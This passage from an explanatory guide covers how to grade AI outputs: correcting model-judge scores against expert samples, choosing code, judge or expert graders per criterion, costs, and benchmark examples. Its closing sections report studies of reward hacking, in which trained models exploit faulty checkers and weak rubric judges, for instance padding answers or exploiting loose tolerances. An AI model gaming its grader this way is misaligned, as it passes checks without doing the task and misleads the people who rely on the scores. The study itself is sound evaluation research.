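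A tester may want the sample to include extra rejections by the judge, or extra outputs of a new kind. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly sample of about 300 items, divided according to the judge's decision and favouring newer items. An average from such a sample must weight each group by its share of all outputs. Suppose an expert grades 100 of model A's passes and finds 6 that should have failed, then grades 100 of its rejections and finds 21 that should have passed. If rejections are 28 per cent of all replies, the correction adds 0.28 × 21 − 0.72 × 6 ≈ 1.6 points to the score. Treating the 200 grades as one random sample would wrongly add (21 − 6) / 200 = 7.5 points.

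Some testers use early results to choose which outputs the experts grade next. Most versions of prediction-powered inference don't allow for this, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), though newer ones do. The extra complexity may not be worth it for a simple average. Yitao Li's *Who Drifted* (2026) cites a proof that choosing the most uncertain cases is no better in the long run than sampling at a fixed rate.

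### How many expert grades are enough

Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert grades for each model or condition, and the accompanying software reports no corrected statistics below 15. But 30 grades give only a rough estimate. These are the approximate 95 per cent margins of error for model A, in percentage points:

| Expert grades | Expert grades alone | With 2,000 automatic grades (tuned method) |
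|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±15.7 | ±10.5 |
| 100 | ±8.6 | ±5.9 |
| 200 | ±6.1 | ±4.3 |
| 800 | ±3.0 | ±2.4 |

A tester can plan for other cases with a formula that Arawjo gives for the equivalent number of expert grades, where m is the number of expert grades, N is the total number of outputs and ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the expert's:

equivalent expert grades = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

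For model A, ρ² is about 0.56, so 200 expert grades plus 2,000 additional automatic grades are worth about 406 expert grades. Even unlimited automatic grades would raise that to only about 453. To go further, the tester needs a better judge or more expert time. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, and using the expert grades alone if it is below 0.2.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 grades produce an interval less than 10 points wide. The judge in that example passes 30 per cent of outputs and has a 30 per cent false accept rate, so the corrected pass rate is zero. If the same judge passed 70 per cent of outputs, Lee and colleagues' formula would give an interval about 17 points wide from 200 grades.

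Comparing two versions of the same system is harder still. They usually succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so the difference between them depends on the few tasks where their results differ. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) found that with 80 expert-graded tasks, adding a judge would narrow the interval for such a comparison by only 5 per cent.

### When the experts disagree

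All these methods correct the score towards the experts' grades, so if the experts are too lenient, the corrected score will be too. Lee and colleagues assume that the experts agree or have a rule for settling disputes. Prediction-powered inference can also use the average of the experts' grades, such as 0.5 when one expert passes a reply and another fails it.

Averaging the experts' grades hides their disagreement, however, so it helps to run the correction separately for each expert as well. If model A scores 74 per cent by one expert's standard and 66 per cent by another's, and chance can't explain the gap, collecting more grades won't resolve the disagreement. The experts need to discuss the criterion, as they would when reviewing a rubric. Arawjo advises against using a judge at all where people can't reach substantial agreement.

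### Rechecking when something changes

The company that provides a judge may update it without notice, which can change the scores even though the graded system hasn't changed. Yitao Li proposes keeping a fixed set of outputs with expert grades and having the current judge regrade some of them regularly. Since the outputs and the expert grades stay the same, a lasting shift in the judge's grades means the judge has changed. In 60 simulated runs with a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash, this method detected the change every time and never attributed it to the graded system.

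The tester has to allow for repeated checking. Testers often run an ordinary significance test after every new grade, but each test is another chance of a false alarm. This practice raised an alarm in 75 per cent of runs on data in which nothing had changed. Yitao Li uses a sequential test, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit.

A fixed set of expert-graded outputs can't reveal a change in the judge's accuracy caused by changes in the outputs it grades. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can agree less with people when users' behaviour, the application's policies or the mix of cases changes. A better model can also make more convincing mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge working without reference answers accepted 32 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers and 83 per cent of a stronger model's.

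Jiapeng Li examined this problem in 20 pairs of successive coding-agent configurations on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the test results as the reference. The judges accepted more of the failed repairs when the agents were more capable. When Li corrected the new version's score using error rates measured on the old one, the error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Each new version therefore needs its own expert sample, even if the judge is the same.

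### Auditing code checks in the same way

Both corrections also apply to automatic graders that aren't language models, such as code tests. For example, with Datacurve's error rates for SWE-Bench Pro's tests (8.5 per cent false accepts and 24 per cent false rejects), a score of 49 per cent corrects to (0.49 − 0.085) / 0.675 = 60 per cent.

Making automatic tests stricter doesn't remove the need for expert grades. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, in which the original tests accepted 15.3 per cent of one model's programs that an extended set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of the rejected programs were wrong.

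Code checks may make so few errors that a sample contains none. If an expert reviews 200 random verdicts and agrees with them all, the error rate could still be about 1.5 per cent. Prediction-powered inference would then treat the code checks as perfect. Arawjo therefore suggests adding two invented disagreements to each model's sample, one in each direction, and disclosing them.

Code checks also need a new audit when the graded system changes. The `payment_correct` check rejects repayment terms stated per $1,000 borrowed. If the lender's AI system rarely states them that way, an audit may find almost no false rejects. But if a new version usually states them that way, the false reject rate will rise sharply, even though the check's code hasn't changed.

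## Choosing a grader for each criterion

A tester has to choose a grader before an audit can measure how often it errs. Code can check only some qualities of a piece of work, so it works best to choose a grader separately for each criterion.

### Seven questions

For each criterion, the tester can ask:

1. Would two experts working separately reach the same verdict? If not, rewrite the criterion. If they still disagree, no automatic grader can settle the matter, so report each expert's verdicts or ask several experts which output they prefer.
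2. Can someone state the correct result before seeing the output? If so, store it, or write the rule that produces it. Use code if the answer has a fixed form, such as a number or a date. Use a model judge that has the correct answer if people could word it in many ways.
3. If many different outputs could be correct, can code read a property that they all share, such as a passed test or a refund in a database? If so, use code. If not, write a rubric criterion for a model judge or an expert.
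4. Could a bad output have that property too? If so, keep the code check and add a rubric criterion for whatever it misses.
5. Which error costs more? If passing bad work is worse, have a second grader review the passes. If failing good work is worse, have it review the failures.
6. How many outputs need grading? For a few dozen, use an expert. For thousands, use code or a model judge.
7. Will anyone train a model against the grade? If so, avoid graders that a model could satisfy without doing the task, and keep a different grader out of the training to check the results.

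Anthropic recommends using code graders where possible, model judges where necessary, and human graders sparingly, to validate the other two. This is a sensible default, but a code check may not be worth the money even when it is possible to write.

### When a grader pays for itself

If a code check costs $4,000 to write and almost nothing to run, and an expert charges $25 to grade each output, the check pays for itself at 4,000 / 25 = 160 outputs.

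A model judge also has a starting cost, because the tester has to compare its verdicts with an expert's. Suppose the prompt costs $500 to write, an expert grades 100 outputs for calibration ($2,500), and each verdict then costs 20 cents. The total costs are:

| Outputs | Expert | Model judge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,500 | $3,020 | $4,000 |
| 160 | $4,000 | $3,032 | $4,000 |
| 1,000 | $25,000 | $3,200 | $4,000 |
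| 10,000 | $250,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |

The expert is cheapest up to 120 outputs, the judge from 121 to 5,000, and code after that.

These figures assume that the check replaces the expert completely. If the expert still has to read each output for other criteria, automating one criterion might save only $5 of the $25, and the check would have to grade 800 outputs to recover its cost. This is a good reason to either automate several criteria at once or leave them all to the expert.

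The comparison also depends on how many versions of the graded system are tested, since each one needs a new expert sample. Suppose the tester grades 1,000 outputs from each version, using 100 expert grades to recalibrate the judge or 40 to audit the code. After two versions, the judge has cost $5,900 and the code $6,000. After three, the judge has cost $8,600 and the code $7,000.

The cheaper grader can cost more once its mistakes are included. Suppose the judge costs $3,200 and the code costs $4,000 before counting mistakes. Of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong. A false accept costs $300 to put right, and a false reject costs $25 for an expert to recheck. If the judge accepts 10 per cent of the wrong outputs and rejects 5 per cent of the right ones, its mistakes cost 10 × $300 + 45 × $25 = $4,125, bringing its total to $7,325. If the code accepts 2 per cent of the wrong outputs and rejects 3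 per cent of the right ones, its mistakes cost 2 × $300 + 27 × $25 = $1,275, bringing its total to $5,275. These prices are invented, so testers can substitute their own. The cost of a false accept is usually the most important one to estimate carefully.

### Tax: a deadline the client didn't ask about

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests agents on professional tax work. In one task, a client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether closing the sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. Up to $250,000 of her gain is exempt if she lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly told her that both dates qualify but didn't warn her that she will stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. She could lose the exemption if the sale fell through and she took a long time to find another buyer. Claude Opus mentioned the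 August 2027 deadline in all five of its attempts, and OpenAI's Astra mentioned it in none of its five.

Code can calculate the deadline. If Anna lived in the condo for the two years up to August 2024, the five years before the sale have to reach back to August 2022, and they do so only until August 2027. But a search for "August 2027" would also accept a reply that told her to wait until after that date. A rubric for this task might therefore divide the work like this:

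| Criterion | What decides the choice | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Says that both closing dates qualify | An expert can state the answer in advance | Code if the agent fills in a form, otherwise a model judge with the answer |
| Warns that Anna stops qualifying around the end of August 2027 | The date is known, but a wrong reply could also contain it | Model judge with the date and its meaning |
| Explains the deadline so that Anna can act on it | Code can't read this, but experts would probably agree | Model judge, calibrated against experts |
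| Raises any other issue that could cost Anna money | Nobody can list every such issue in advance | Expert, on a sample of replies |

The expert who wrote the criterion has already identified the deadline as important, so the model judge doesn't have to. Tax experts write Surge AI's tasks and criteria, and each task then goes through three layers of expert review. The company sells this kind of expert work, but the condo case is still fair because most clients would want to know about the deadline.

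An attempt at a DAYJOB tax task passes if it meets at least 95 per cent of the criteria. If the criteria count equally, a reply that omitted only the deadline would fail a rubric of 19 criteria (94.7 per cent) but pass one of 20 (95 per cent). Because this omission is so expensive, including the deadline should be a gate, so that a reply without it fails however many criteria the rubric has.

The best pass rates are 10.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 9.6 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 9.2 for Claude Opus 5.5. If all 50 tasks had five attempts, as the condo task did, these rates correspond to 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, so the differences are too small to rank the three models with much confidence.

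Other tax work suits code much better. In *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, agents fill in federal tax returns for 55 invented taxpayers and must ask a simulated taxpayer for any missing facts. A program calculates the correct returns from 3,142 rules, each linked to one form field and an official source. A certified accountant checked every rule and reviewed every return.

Claude Opus 5.5 got all the key fields right in 64.0 per cent of cases, more than any other model. Claude Fable 5.1 got the final result right in 81.8 per cent, so at least 17.8 per cent of its returns had the right final result but at least one wrong key field. A check on the final result alone would miss these errors.

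Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) falls between the two. It has 193 research questions, mostly on corporate tax, and a model judge grades the answers against experts' rubrics. About 40 per cent of the checks are gates. The score also depends on whether the cited sources exist:

task score = rubric score × (0.7 + 0.3 × share of citations that lead to a real, authoritative document)

An answer with perfect content but only invented sources would therefore keep 70 per cent of its score. That seems generous for professional advice, but a rubric can require a particular source.

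Calculations were the easiest category, with a best score of 88 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for forms and filings and 71 per cent for disputes and precedents. A tax test limited to calculations, which code checks most easily, would therefore make the models look better than they are. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best overall score, 77.6 per cent, but met every check on only 49.2 per cent of the questions.

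One public question shows why gates need a second expert's opinion. It is about whether two states refund a tax credit that is larger than a partner's tax bill. Eleven of the 18 models scored zero because they failed a compulsory check on how New York treats a partner with credits from more than one business, though the question doesn't mention such a partner. If a second tax expert, given only the question, would also call this detail essential, the zeros are fair. Otherwise, models that miss it should lose only a few points.

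### Medicine and software

*Rubrics as Rewards* includes a medical example about a 65 kg patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. By the standard formula, the patient needs a total of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq) of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 mEq in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm.

Code can check both numbers if the system enters them in labelled fields, although physicians have to set the acceptable range for the dose. In free text, a model judge needs to identify which number is the recommendation. Under the example's weights, a reply that did the calculation correctly but then recommended giving all 780 mEq in four hours, more than five times the advised dose, could score 7 out of 22, or 32 per cent. A reply with a dose outside the acceptable range should therefore fail outright,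 whatever its other scores. A physician should also review a sample of the replies that pass, because a false accept could injure someone.

In software, Anthropic gives the example of a login page that accepts an empty password. Two tests check that the repaired page rejects an empty or missing password, and a model judge uses a rubric to assess the quality of the code. Both tests would also pass if the page rejected everyone. Asking question 4 reveals this problem, which can be fixed by adding a test that a correct password works. The rubric is then needed only for qualities that tests can't measure, such as readability.

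### Which graders current benchmarks use

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the scoring method for each of the nine tests in the company's Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of models:

| Test | Work | How it is scored | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Projects that produce files | Pairwise comparisons on rubric-graded success, analysis and presentation | 15% |
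| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows in business software | Objective completion, with no credit after a forbidden action | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | Model judge with a rubric, and every criterion must pass | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source code | Tests, and a model judge with a rubric, with some checks as gates | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | Tests | 10% |
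| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific command-line tasks | Tests | 15% |
| CritPt v2 | Science problems answered with numbers, formulas or functions | Official grading server | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | Accuracy and hallucination rate | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | Model judge that compares the answer with a stored one | 10% |

If CritPt's server runs ordinary code, code alone grades about 40 per cent of the index. The choices mostly follow the questions above. Tests grade work that can be run, a model judge compares short answers that can be worded in different ways, and rubrics cover documents. The list doesn't mention human graders for any of the nine tests, presumably because the company has thousands of outputs to grade for every new model.

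Artificial Analysis also runs a version of Harvey's legal benchmark, which Harvey helped to adapt. According to *AI Model Evaluations*, three judges grade each document criterion by criterion, and a document with a serious invented claim gets no credit even if it meets every criterion. The no-credit rule is a good answer to question 4, because a memo can cover every required point and still cite a contract term that doesn't exist.

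Changing the judge can also change these scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading models, and scores rose slightly while the rankings stayed largely the same.

### When the grade becomes a training reward

In the usual training method, a model writes several responses to the same problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. Suppose the grader makes random errors, accepting 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejecting 20 per cent of right ones. Right answers then score 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The gap is 0.6 instead of 1, so the model learns more slowly, but it still becomes more likely to answer correctly.

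Suppose a grader is perfect except that it accepts every response with some irrelevant feature, and only 1 per cent of the model's responses have that feature. A test before training would find a false accept rate of about 1 per cent, which looks excellent. But if the model solves 30 per cent of the problems, an ordinary response gets an average reward of 0.3, while a response with the feature gets 1. Training therefore makes the feature more common until nearly every response has it. Nearly all responses then get the same reward, which leaves the model almost nothing to learn from.

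Gupta and Joshi's survey finds this pattern across many experiments. In one, a model's score on competition problems rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent even though the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9 per cent. In another, a model scored 85.6 per cent on arithmetic with a correct checker. When the checker had a learnable fault, the model scored either 64.3 or 0.6 per cent, depending on the fault.

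Random errors can still do harm. A different model collapsed when the rewards for 30 per cent of questions were reversed, and random errors can lower the final score if the amount of training is fixed. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

For the arithmetic experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) put known faults into a checker for sums of long decimals. Their models solved about 20 per cent of the problems at first and about 90 per cent after training with a correct checker. With a faulty checker, the outcome depended on what the model had to do to exploit the fault. If the model could exploit it while still reasoning properly, its accuracy stopped improving too early. If the fault rewarded a worse method, the model lost ability it already had.

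Egashira and colleagues found that a checker with a loose numeric tolerance stopped a model from improving. After about 50 of 500 training steps, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer, because the model had learned to get close and got no extra reward for being exact. They then halved the tolerance by allowing errors only above the correct answer, or only below it. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the final results were worse. A grader's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe for training.

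False rejects did much less damage. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost normally. So if a tester expects to train a model against the grade, a strict answer checker is usually safer than a lenient judge, even if the two make the same number of mistakes.

A trustworthy grader can help even when used only occasionally. When the researchers used a correct checker for one step in ten, they recovered most of the lost progress, but they had to use it for every second step to prevent a collapse. Because an expensive grader doesn't have to grade everything, it is more useful than the break-even calculation suggests.

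### Training on rubric scores

Rubrics extend this kind of training to work that has no single correct answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* comes from Scale AI, which sells training data. Its researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical questions using several rewards, then tested it on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Model judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
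| Model judge's overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Mark guided by a model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Mark guided by a model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Mark guided by a human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. The human-written rubrics did no better than the model's, so expert time may be better spent on good reference answers than on writing every criterion, at least for training. In a separate comparison, the best rubric reward produced relative gains over the plain overall mark of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench gain may partly reflect the model learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded that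 test. The GPQA-Diamond gain doesn't have this problem.

Mehta and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 ComplexConstraints tasks. The reward was the share of the experts' criteria that GPT-5 mini judged a response to have met. On held-out tasks, that share rose from 57.9 to 73.4 per cent, almost level with the 73.9 per cent scored by a model about 60 times larger without this training. The trained model also improved on two instruction-following tests from other organisations, from 28.2 to 36.6 per cent and from 41.1 to 51.2 per cent.

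The gains on outside tests are the stronger evidence, because the model can't have got them just by learning the quirks of Surge AI's rubrics. But the results come from a single training run, and the researchers didn't train the same model on the same tasks with model-written rubrics. The experiment shows that expert rubrics work as a reward, but not whether they are worth their extra cost.

A weak judge can undo the benefit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, also at Scale AI, trained models on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger judge. Every 25 steps, three leading models checked the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent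 with the stronger judge. The most common mistake was crediting a response that met only one part of a two-part criterion, which is another reason to split such criteria before training.

Even the stronger judge couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. The three leading models judged the trained medical model's answers better than the original model's on 85.8 per cent of the prompts when they used the rubric, but judged the original's better on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers had gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent was for avoiding faults or getting facts right.

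An automated process generated those rubrics, so experts might have written better ones. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics have a milder version of the same imbalance (76 per cent against 23). Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether more penalties would solve the problem, but developers could try adding some for errors and padding. It would also be wise to have experts compare answers from before and after training without showing them the rubric.
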